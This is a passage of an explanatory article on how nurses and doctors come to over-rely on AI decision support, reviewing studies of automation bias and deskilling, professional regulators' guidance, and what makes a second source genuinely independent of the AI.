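# Independent Sources, Clinical Supervision and Peer Discussion as Checks on Over-Reliance on AI in Nursing and Medicine

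## What over-reliance on AI means in clinical work

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) in nursing and medicine means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act on a problem because the AI raised no alarm. Nurses and doctors who use AI often hear that they should keep other sources of information at hand and discuss their use of AI with supervisors and colleagues. An AI error that one clinician has missed may still come to light if another source or person contradicts it. This requires that the second source be wrong on different cases from the AI, that the clinician consult it, and that the clinician side with the right one when the two conflict. The benefit must also justify the time and attention required, both of which are short on a hospital ward. Few researchers have tested these practices directly, and much of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields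 such as aviation and medication checking, although over-reliance itself is better documented.

### The tools

Risk-scoring tools run in the background of the electronic record and use vital signs, laboratory results and other data to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or need extra care. Nurses see these scores and alerts constantly because they watch patients hour by hour. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Nursing* lists risk prediction and the early detection of deterioration among the tasks that AI now supports, along with automated documentation and care planning. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and physicians' reasoning, points out that hundreds of US hospitals deployed one such tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently. It also cites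 industry estimates that health systems apply one class of algorithm, which selects patients for additional care, to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

AI image readers mark suspicious areas on mammograms or draw boxes around possible polyps on live colonoscopy video. The evidence of benefit is strongest for these tools. In a Swedish screening trial of more than 105,000 women, AI-supported reading raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%.

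Large language models (LLMs), such as the model behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language. Some work directly on the patient's file. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that Stanford Medicine has rolled out ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical records. Related tools draft the clinical note. A mistake in the note can affect later care, because the next nurse or doctor reads it as a record of what happened.

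Some of these tools take more work to check than others. An endoscopist can quickly inspect a region that a tool marks with a box, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis oneself. Sánchez hypothesizes that this may be why AI has helped clinicians more with images than with open-ended diagnosis.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

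Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Human-factors researchers in aviation described it first, and others later documented it in clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a patient. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a doctor starts a treatment because a chatbot proposed the wrong diagnosis. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a nurse passes over a deteriorating patient because the dashboard shows "low risk".

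Omission errors are easy to underrate because nothing visible happens at the time. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included extra AI errors, so the figures do not carry over to routine screening. But AI tools often miss cases outside the laboratory too. When researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who assumed that patients without an alert did not have sepsis would have missed most of the patients who did.

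Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is a lapse in monitoring a machine. For example, a nurse might stop looking at the raw vital signs because the dashboard has been right for weeks. Automation bias affects the decision, and it can occur even when a nurse has read the vital signs carefully but lets the score outweigh them. The two often occur together, particularly in omission errors, but they need different remedies. A reminder to look at the patient's data addresses complacency but does little for a clinician who looked and then discounted what they saw.

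Nor is every acceptance of AI advice a bias. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, draws on an older framework by Lee and See, in which trust is appropriate when it matches what the system has shown it can do. He also gives a formula that makes the point precise. Let *A* be the accuracy of the AI, *p* the accuracy of the clinician working alone, and *R* the probability that the clinician follows the AI. The expected error rate of the two together is then

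*R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *p*).

Suppose the AI is right in 95% of cases and the nurse in 85%. A nurse who always follows the AI errs in 5% of cases, one who never follows it in 15%, and one who follows it half the time, regardless of whether it is right, in 10%. Always following the AI is the best of these three policies, although each of the remaining errors counts as over-reliance. A clinician can do better than 5% only by following right advice more often than wrong advice, which requires telling them apart at least some of the time. A second source or a colleague should supply that ability.

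The opposite fault, under-reliance, means rejecting correct AI advice, and it can also be harmful. In a trial that Sánchez appraises, Goh and colleagues randomised 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have prompted the model poorly, but the researchers tested neither explanation.

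### Two measures of reliance

How often a clinician agrees with an AI is a poor measure of over-reliance or under-reliance, because agreement rises whether the accepted advice is right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several older measures of this kind, including the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that separate over-reliance from under-reliance, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. For these measures, the clinician judges the case alone, sees the AI's advice, then judges again.

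Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the clinician kept their own answer, counting only cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The table below uses invented numbers for a nurse who decides, for each of 100 patients, whether a doctor should come within the hour.

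| First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | Patients | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Agreement, both right |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Correct switch to the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Agreement, both wrong |

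RAIR is 12 out of 18, or 67%, and RSR is 9 out of 15, or 60%. The nurse alone was right about 75 patients, the AI about 78, and the nurse with the AI about 81, so the tool helped on balance even though the nurse abandoned six right answers because of it. A nurse who always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, while one who always ignored it would have the reverse.

The first and last rows count towards neither measure because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the first judgement and the advice agree. The last row still matters for checking, since it contains seven of the nurse's 19 wrong final decisions, and in those seven no disagreement with the AI warned of the error. A rule of looking further only when one disagrees with the AI would miss all seven, and only a source outside both the nurse and the AI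 could correct them.

Measured values are not far from the invented ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to cases, first unaided and then with an LLM. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, which means that physicians gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the model wrongly contradicted it. Adding a supporting citation to the model's advice raised RAIR from 34% to 77% and lowered RSR from 92% to 35%. Physicians evidently treated the citation as a reason to believe the advice whether or not it was right, which is a reason not to count an AI's own references as a second source.

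Both measures require clinicians to make a judgement before they see the AI's score or suggestion. In much clinical work they can't, because it is on the screen from the start. Researchers then have to compare groups or conditions with correct and incorrect advice.

### Physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short descriptions of fictitious patients). Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three of the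 vignettes. Use was voluntary, and about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician. Three physicians scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps. They did not know which group each answer came from.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. The flawed group's advice contained errors in only three of the six vignettes, so the average over all six probably understates the loss on those three. Because the researchers planted the errors, the age of the model matters little to the result, but the trial also gives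 no estimate of how often a chatbot misleads a physician in ordinary use.

Physicians in both groups could also use conventional diagnostic resources, yet the misled physicians still did worse. The trial's main outcomes, the reasoning score and the first-choice diagnosis, do not show whether physicians consulted those resources, because both are based only on the answer. A physician who never looked beyond ChatGPT would receive the same low mark as one who found a contradiction elsewhere and sided with ChatGPT, although the first needs a prompt to check and the second needs help resolving the conflict.

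The 14-point difference is also only between wrong and right AI advice. Every physician had access to some AI advice, so the trial does not show how the misled physicians would have done without it. Every physician had also received the training. As Sánchez observes, the trial shows that training did not prevent the harm in this group, but it does not estimate the effect of training.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a more basic objection. They argue that any wrong information misleads people, whether or not a machine produced it, so a drop in accuracy after wrong advice does not prove automation bias. An experiment that Sánchez reports offers some support. Researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases.

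A third group in the Pakistani trial would show whether the errors did more harm because they came from ChatGPT. This group would receive the same recommendations, with the same errors and wording, attributed to an experienced colleague. If its members lost as many points as the ChatGPT group, the AI source would not have added to the harm. A larger loss in the ChatGPT group would be automation bias in the strict sense. A fourth group using only conventional resources would provide the missing baseline.

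The objection seems right about what the trial can prove, and it complicates the advice to consult someone else. If physicians follow a mistaken expert as readily as a mistaken machine, a colleague is a safeguard only when the colleague is right and the AI is wrong. A colleague who has read the same AI output and accepted its error reinforces the wrong answer.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

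A larger study in nursing had a result that was, if anything, starker. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how each participant monitored ten patients remotely and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. Good performance meant reporting high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

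All participants saw the patient's demographic data, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added: nothing, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations. They chose past cases from intensive care so that the algorithm did well on some and badly on others.

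*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. A loss of 100% means that they could no longer tell them apart, and a greater loss means that they worried more about non-emergency patients than emergency ones.

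The algorithm in this experiment did poorly on some cases that nurses without AI handled easily, so nurse and machine erred on different patients, as a good check requires. But nurses who saw the wrong predictions lost their advantage on those patients and did not correct the machine. Vital signs and laboratory results that contradicted the prediction were on the same screen, and in one condition annotations pointed to the relevant values. The annotations hardly altered the effect of the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar that, Rayo said, "swept everything else away". The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. The researchers do not attribute the failure to laziness or to a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI.

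The experiment has limits as a guide to ward work. It included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to support separate conclusions about qualified staff, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. The participants also judged records, whereas a nurse on a ward can walk to the bed, speak to the patient and take the pulse again. This first-hand observation may well be a stronger check than figures on a screen, but the experiment did not include it.

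In an experiment summarised by Tajima, Kücking and colleagues asked 223 working physicians and nurses to judge whether wounds showed maceration, a softening of the skin through moisture. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, and incorrect advice significantly reduced accuracy. The two professions therefore face a similar problem, although doctors can often choose whether to consult a chatbot, while nurses tend to receive risk scores without asking for them.

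### The loss of unaided skill

The errors described so far each occur in a single case, at the moment of decision. A slower harm would be deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use. The best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

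Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI detection into routine practice. Among 19 experienced endoscopists, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association persisted after adjustment for other factors.

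This study was observational and did not assign patients or periods at random. Sánchez notes that seasonal variation, a general trend or a change in the mix of patients could each account for some of the fall. The mix of patients is a particular worry because those whom doctors examined without AI once it was available may have differed from those they examined before. Three months is also too short to show that a loss lasts.

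A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, with no significant change. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal, not significantly different from the level before AI.

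The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary and may fade once doctors stop using AI. That is possible, but it would do little to help a hospital that plans to keep using AI and needs its staff to manage when the AI fails. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the interval around the estimate for the experienced group is compatible with a modest loss. Deskilling in colonoscopy still seems to be an open question, though the Polish result is a warning sign.

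In the study *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, some of the 14 nurses interviewed feared that over-reliance on AI could weaken critical thinking and clinical judgement, especially when its output is wrong or does not fit the situation. Interviews like these can show that nurses are aware of the risk, but not whether their skills have declined.

If unaided skill does decline, the measures of reliance may not show it. RSR counts only cases in which the clinician's first judgement was right. A nurse who has lost the ability to recognise a deteriorating patient has fewer such cases, but may keep the same RSR on those that remain. The lost cases move to the last row of the table, where the nurse and the AI agree on the wrong answer.

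## What professional bodies ask of nurses and doctors

Most regulators and professional associations that have written about AI tell clinicians to check its output. Few say what to check it against, and their guidance rarely mentions discussion with a supervisor or colleagues. Regulators' standards are binding, because regulators license clinicians and can discipline those who break them. Regulators also publish advice on how those standards apply to AI. Associations, which represent their members, can only make recommendations.

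### Nursing

The College of Registered Nurses of Alberta (CRNA), which regulates the Canadian province's registered nurses, gives the most specific advice. In its 2025 practice advice, *Artificial Intelligence*, it says nurses should cross-check AI output against established clinical guidelines and ask whether it fits their own assessment of the patient. They must also keep up basic skills, such as calculating doses and looking for drug interactions, so that they can confirm the AI's output.

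CRNA includes a sample entry for the patient's record. In it, decision support software suggests a urinary tract infection, and the nurse compares the suggestion with the current assessment, the patient's history and clinical guidelines. All three agree with the software, and the nurse consults a nurse practitioner about antibiotics. A colleague could repeat the check from the entry alone. But CRNA offers no such entry for nurses whose assessment contradicts the software, even though they need the help more.

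CRNA advises nurses who cannot verify an output themselves to seek guarantees of reliability from the employer or the vendor. This makes sense for a research tool that a hospital has just introduced, but it does little for a nurse with a doubtful alert, because a generally reliable tool can still be wrong about a particular patient. CRNA also says that nurses' trust in a robot can grow when their own assessments keep confirming the robot's, but this holds only while nurses continue to make their own assessments.

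Alberta's licensed practical nurses have their own regulator, the College of Licensed Practical Nurses of Alberta (CLPNA). CLPNA's *Artificial Intelligence Use in LPN Practice* (2025) holds them accountable for knowing when they are using AI and being able to identify inaccurate information, although CLPNA acknowledges that many programs do not tell users when AI is in use. Nurses should take "appropriate measures" to confirm results and discard any that do not represent the client's condition. They should also report any concerns to the provider most responsible for the client or to their employer. Reporting involves a second person, but CLPNA does not specify how soon nurses should report or what that person should then examine.

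The College of Nurses of Ontario (CNO), by contrast, mostly poses questions. *Artificial intelligence in nursing practice* lists prompts for reflection, such as whether nurses could perform the task without AI and how they can assess the accuracy of the output. The questions are good, but CNO leaves nurses to answer them. CNO is firmer about records. *Can Nurses Use Artificial Intelligence Tools to Document Client Care?* summarises a documentation standard, in force since 1 February 2026, under which nurses must review and verify any AI-generated note so that it reflects their own assessment, judgement and interventions. Nurses can compare the note with what they saw and did, but the comparison is only as good as their memory by the time the draft appears.

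The Nurses Association of New Brunswick (NANB) makes the clearest demand for a second source. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2024), nurses may use chatbots such as ChatGPT only with caution and alongside other credible evidence, because the information chatbots give is not verifiable. NANB does not explain what nurses should do when the chatbot and the other evidence disagree.

In Australia, the same guidance covers nurses and doctors. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) refers nurses to guidance from the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra), which works with the boards of all the registered professions. Under Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, practitioners must apply human judgement to any AI output, even if the national device regulator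 has approved the tool. They should read the product information, including which patient groups the developer tested the tool on and where it should not be used. They are also responsible for the accuracy of notes produced by an AI scribe. Ahpra does not mention checking a second source or discussion with colleagues.

The Australian College of Nursing (ACN), a professional body without disciplinary powers, published a position statement in July 2024. The college asks nurses to use their knowledge and critical thinking to ensure that AI gives safe answers, to know when to question a result, and to stay able to do the tasks that AI takes over (ACN, 2024). It also urges them to report incidents, citing a study by Lyell and colleagues of 266 safety reports on AI-enabled medical devices. Of these reports, 16% involved harm to a patient and 66% a potential hazard, while only 4% described a near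 miss in which a user stepped in to prevent harm. The 4% figure does not measure how often users catch errors, because a nurse who corrects one has little reason to report it.

The American Nurses Association (ANA) is one of the few bodies to name automation bias. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) describes the outcome of a meeting ANA held on 22 April 2026. The participants counted automation bias and the erosion of professional judgement among the main risks to patients, and wanted nurses to have final authority in all care decisions. Pennic describes no method of checking, but ANA plans to produce a "Nursing AI Playbook" with practical guidance, which may include one.

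UK nurses do not yet have specific rules on AI, so they have to apply general duties to it themselves. The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) sets their binding standards in its Code. NMC's *Initial feedback on the Code calls for greater focus on AI* (2025) reports that nurses and midwives wanted clearer standards on AI tools. NMC (2026) announced plans to consult from September to December 2026 on a draft Code with stronger wording on the safe use of AI, and to develop separate guidance on using technology. The new Code is due in autumn 2027, according to NMC's *Survey of nursing and midwifery workforce seeks views on AI and workplaces* (2026).

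The NMC already requires nurses to have a reflective discussion with another registered nurse, midwife or nursing associate as part of revalidation, the process for renewing their registration every three years. It proposes a larger role for these discussion partners, but its announcement does not connect them with AI. A pair could choose to discuss how they use AI. With only one meeting every three years, they would be examining habits, since any harm from a particular error would have happened long before.

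### Medicine

In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) applies its existing standards for doctors to new tools in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and they must report adverse incidents involving software that put anyone at risk. The GMC does not describe how to check an AI output, and it says it cannot tell doctors what to do in individual situations. The Royal College of General Practitioners notes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that no national guidance deals specifically with AI in general practice, although a new regulatory framework for AI in healthcare is due in 2026.

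The Medical Council of New Zealand, which regulates the country's doctors, published fuller guidance in March 2026. Its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) says that doctors should check the accuracy of any AI output "as far as is reasonably practicable" and confirm that it suits the individual patient before they use it or put it in the record. They should also use AI only in areas where they are skilled and can interpret its output accurately. This second condition partly serves the purpose of an independent source, because it limits AI to questions on which doctors have knowledge of their own to compare with its output. It also rules out questions outside a doctor's own field, which are the ones many doctors would most like to ask a chatbot.

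The Council's rules on records may unintentionally make rejecting an AI recommendation slightly more work than accepting it. Doctors should note any use of AI that influences a clinical decision. They should also record their reasons for rejecting an AI recommendation if doing so has significant implications for care, but they need not justify accepting the same recommendation unless the use of AI was itself outside usual practice. The rule protects patients from careless dismissal of good advice. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would remove the difference in work.

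The American Medical Association (AMA) has the most extensive policy, though as an association it cannot bind physicians. Gold (2026), in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, reprints the main provisions. Decisions that AI influences should include points where a "qualified human" can intervene, which the AMA defines as a licensed physician able to provide the same service without AI. Physicians should apply their judgement earlier in the plan of care when the potential harm is greater. AI may not generate records on a physician's behalf without the physician's consent and final review. The AMA specifies who should check AI output and roughly when, but not what the physician should compare it with.

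Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that, under policy adopted at its June 2026 annual meeting, the AMA will work with developers and regulators on standards for how decision support software attributes its evidence and explains its results. Depending on the tool, this could include grading the medical evidence and its sources, according to the AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

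The closest thing to a demand for peer discussion is a resolution that Gold submitted to the AMA's section for hospital medical staff in April 2026. It would have the AMA recommend regular physician-led meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. Such meetings could reveal a pattern of errors that no single doctor would notice. But there would be too many patients to review them all. A hospital with 300 occupied beds, an average stay of five days and an AI risk score for every patient would add about 420 patients to the review each week. The meetings would have to select cases, and Gold does not propose how.

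### The texts compared

The table covers the documents described above and leaves out general duties that don't mention AI, except where noted. "None" means the document contains no such request.

| Body | Verify AI output | Source other than the AI | Supervision | Peers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNA | Yes | Yes: guidelines, own assessment | None | Only teamwork on data governance | Advice on applying binding standards |
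| CLPNA | Yes, by "appropriate measures" | None named | None, but report concerns to responsible provider or employer | None | Guideline on applying binding standards |
| CNO, AI page | As a question for reflection | None | None | None | Guidance |
| CNO, documentation standard | Yes, for AI-written notes | Nurse's own assessment | None in CNO's summary | None in CNO's summary | Binding |
| NANB | Of the tool, before and during use | Yes, for chatbots | None | None | Fact sheet |
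| Ahpra, also for the Australian nursing board | Yes, by human judgement | None | None | None | Guidance on binding codes |
| ACN | Yes, by critical thinking | None in the main statement | None in the main statement | None in the main statement | Position statement, not binding |
| ANA, as Pennic reports it | Nurse has final authority | None reported | None reported | None reported | Consensus report, not binding |
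| NMC | No AI-specific duty yet | None | None | Reflective discussion every three years, not specific to AI | Binding Code, under revision |
| GMC | No explicit request | None | None | None | Guidance on binding standards |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | Yes, where reasonably practicable | None | None | None | Guidance, mostly "should" |
| AMA, in Gold's reprint | Yes, by a physician | None | None | Only in Gold's proposal | Association policy, not binding |

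These texts therefore give little support for the common advice to keep other sources at hand and talk to supervisors and colleagues. Teaching plans such as DEFT-AI and some residency programmes' rules for trainees give more guidance on discussion, but they belong to clinical education.

### Being accountable and knowing how to check

A duty to remain accountable settles who must answer for an error after it happens, but gives a nurse no procedure for finding the error beforehand. An instruction on checking specifies an action and something to compare the AI's output with, and a complete one also covers what to do if the two disagree. One way to distinguish such an instruction from a general duty is whether a colleague could later establish that the nurse had complied. For example, a colleague can find out whether a nurse looked up the guideline, but can hardly find out whether the nurse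 thought critically.

The distinction matters because clinicians often cannot recognise a wrong output by thinking about it. Neither the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial nor the participants in the Ohio State experiment did so reliably. CLPNA holds practical nurses accountable for being able to identify inaccurate information, an ability that both groups did not reliably show. Accountability may still make clinicians more careful, but guidelines cannot establish whether it leads them to verify more.

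Regulators can reasonably defend general wording. The GMC describes its guidance as a high-level framework that doctors can apply in different settings, now and as technologies develop. A rule written for software that reads wound photographs would not suit software that drafts notes, and either rule might be out of date in two years. Detailed rules can also be impossible to follow, a problem that New Zealand's phrase "reasonably practicable" helps to avoid.

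This defence works well for a general code of conduct. It is weaker for a document about AI, which clinicians consult because the general code did not answer their question. An instruction can also be useful without being narrow. CRNA's instruction to compare the output with a clinical guideline and with one's own assessment fits in one sentence and makes sense for most tools that give clinical advice.

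General wording also affects who bears the risk. According to Pennic, speakers at the ANA meeting warned of an "accountability vacuum" between the nurse, the institution and the developer, in which nurses could put their licences at risk. AMA policy, as Gold reprints it, would place liability on whoever is best able to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm. A ward nurse who sees a score without the reasons for it is seldom in that position. Disciplinary cases are rare so far. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the NMC received its first four referrals, apparently over the use of AI, in 2025 and one more in 2026, and that one of them has reached a full investigation.

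### Two legal texts

European and US law both address the risk of people relying on software without question, and both place most of the duty on its developers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

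These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first group includes the triage of emergency patients, and the original Act placed medical devices in the second.

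Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest step, because clinicians can know about the bias and still succumb to it. Article 14 does not oblige a hospital to provide a second source for clinical decisions. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, it does require at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The legislators chose not to extend this rule to medicine, which is defensible because having two people check every alert would be hard to staff on a busy ward.

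In the United States, the central text is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, which explains how the agency interprets a 2016 law. Under that law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it. The law binds developers, but neither it nor the guidance requires physicians to carry out the review.

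"Independently" refers to the clinician's judgement. Developers can meet the condition by displaying the reasons and references behind a recommendation, which come from the same software as the recommendation itself. These help when a clinician reads them closely enough to find the flaw. But references can also make wrong advice more persuasive, as the citation experiment described earlier showed, and the better attribution of evidence that the AMA wants carries the same risk.

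The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024) describes a US federal rule, effective from 2025, that requires suppliers of electronic records to disclose specific facts about the predictive tools they include. A hospital can use this information to judge whether a tool suits its patients, but it will not help a nurse decide whether a particular alert is true.

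### A night shift

Suppose a nurse is alone on a surgical ward at three in the morning when the monitoring software flags a patient as likely to have sepsis. The supervisor returns at seven. The patient feels well, though his pulse is somewhat fast and his temperature slightly raised. These can be signs of early infection but are also common after an operation.

CRNA's advice is a good start for this nurse, who can examine the patient, repeat the measurements and compare them with the hospital's sepsis guideline. If the patient meets the criteria for urgent treatment, the nurse should act on them, whether or not the alert was accurate. In the borderline case described here, however, the advice is not enough for the nurse to decide what to do. The nurse cannot get a guarantee from the employer or vendor at that hour, and a guarantee would not settle the matter anyway. CNO's questions are more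 useful before the hospital starts using the software.

CLPNA's instruction to notify the most responsible provider is more useful, because at night it directs the nurse to whichever doctor is on call. Of the two American associations, ANA makes the nurse the final authority in care decisions, while AMA policy counts only a physician as the qualified human who can intervene. These positions are compatible if the nurse decides whether to call and the doctor decides on treatment. But the hard decision at night is whether to call, and neither association offers a threshold for it.

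The simplest rule would be to call the doctor about every alert. If the software gave as many false alerts as the Epic Sepsis Model, the doctor would receive roughly eight calls for each patient who had sepsis. Some hospitals might accept that, given how quickly sepsis can kill. In others, doctors would begin to take the calls less seriously. Only waiting for the supervisor seems clearly wrong, since a four-hour delay could be dangerous if the alert is true. Supervision in the morning can still help the nurse with later alerts.

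A hospital can make the decision easier by writing a protocol in advance. For each kind of alert, the protocol could list the measurements to repeat, the readings that require a call, the person to call at night and a second number in case nobody answers. None of the regulators' texts compared here requires such a protocol, although CRNA wants whoever is responsible for an AI tool to set up an oversight programme, and Ahpra expects practitioners to know their employer's arrangements.

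A duty to verify AI output doesn't help when the software raises no alarm but the patient looks grey and seems confused, because the nurse has no alert to verify. CRNA's more basic principle, that digital tools should not replace the nurse's own assessment, still applies. The nurse's observations are reason enough to call the doctor, whatever the dashboard shows.

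## What makes a second source independent

A clinician who sees that a patient is grey and confused can correct a reassuring dashboard because the software never had access to those signs. The argument for keeping a second source at hand generalises from cases like this. It rests on four premises: the source makes different errors from the AI, clinicians actually use it, they choose correctly when the two conflict, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The following sections test these premises in turn, starting with different errors, because a source that repeats the AI's mistakes helps little however often clinicians consult it.

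### Independence as a matter of errors

A second source is independent of an AI if its errors do not come from the AI or from something that also causes errors in the AI. A different name, maker and method do not guarantee this. Statisticians use a stricter, measurable definition, in which each source is wrong equally often whether the other is right or wrong. For example, if a reference is wrong for 10% of patients and is independent of the AI, it is also wrong for about 10% of the patients for whom the AI is wrong. If it is wrong for half of those patients, it is a much weaker check than its overall accuracy suggests.

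Engineers know the problem from machines with backup parts. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that if a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and its backup fails independently, the chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million. The second figure holds only if the failures are independent. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, which the industry had considered practically impossible. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket received a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later.

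Using a different design for the backup helps less than one might expect. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson put 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder, so even quite different programs fail on them. Similarly, in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Complete independence is therefore rare, and the practical question is how often a second source is right when the AI is wrong.

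### How a source loses its independence

Two tools that read the same record share its gaps. If nobody has entered the latest blood pressure, a sepsis score and a chatbot's summary will both be out of date. The overlap can also come from training. Amoei and colleagues point out that an LLM trained largely on human-written text may absorb the same mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians.

A source may also have copied the AI. Suppose an AI suggests a urinary tract infection, a busy doctor accepts the suggestion, and the next nurse reads "probable urinary tract infection" in the notes. The AI's suggestion and the doctor's note look like two sources to the nurse, but both come from the same software. References that the AI supplies for its own advice have a similar weakness.

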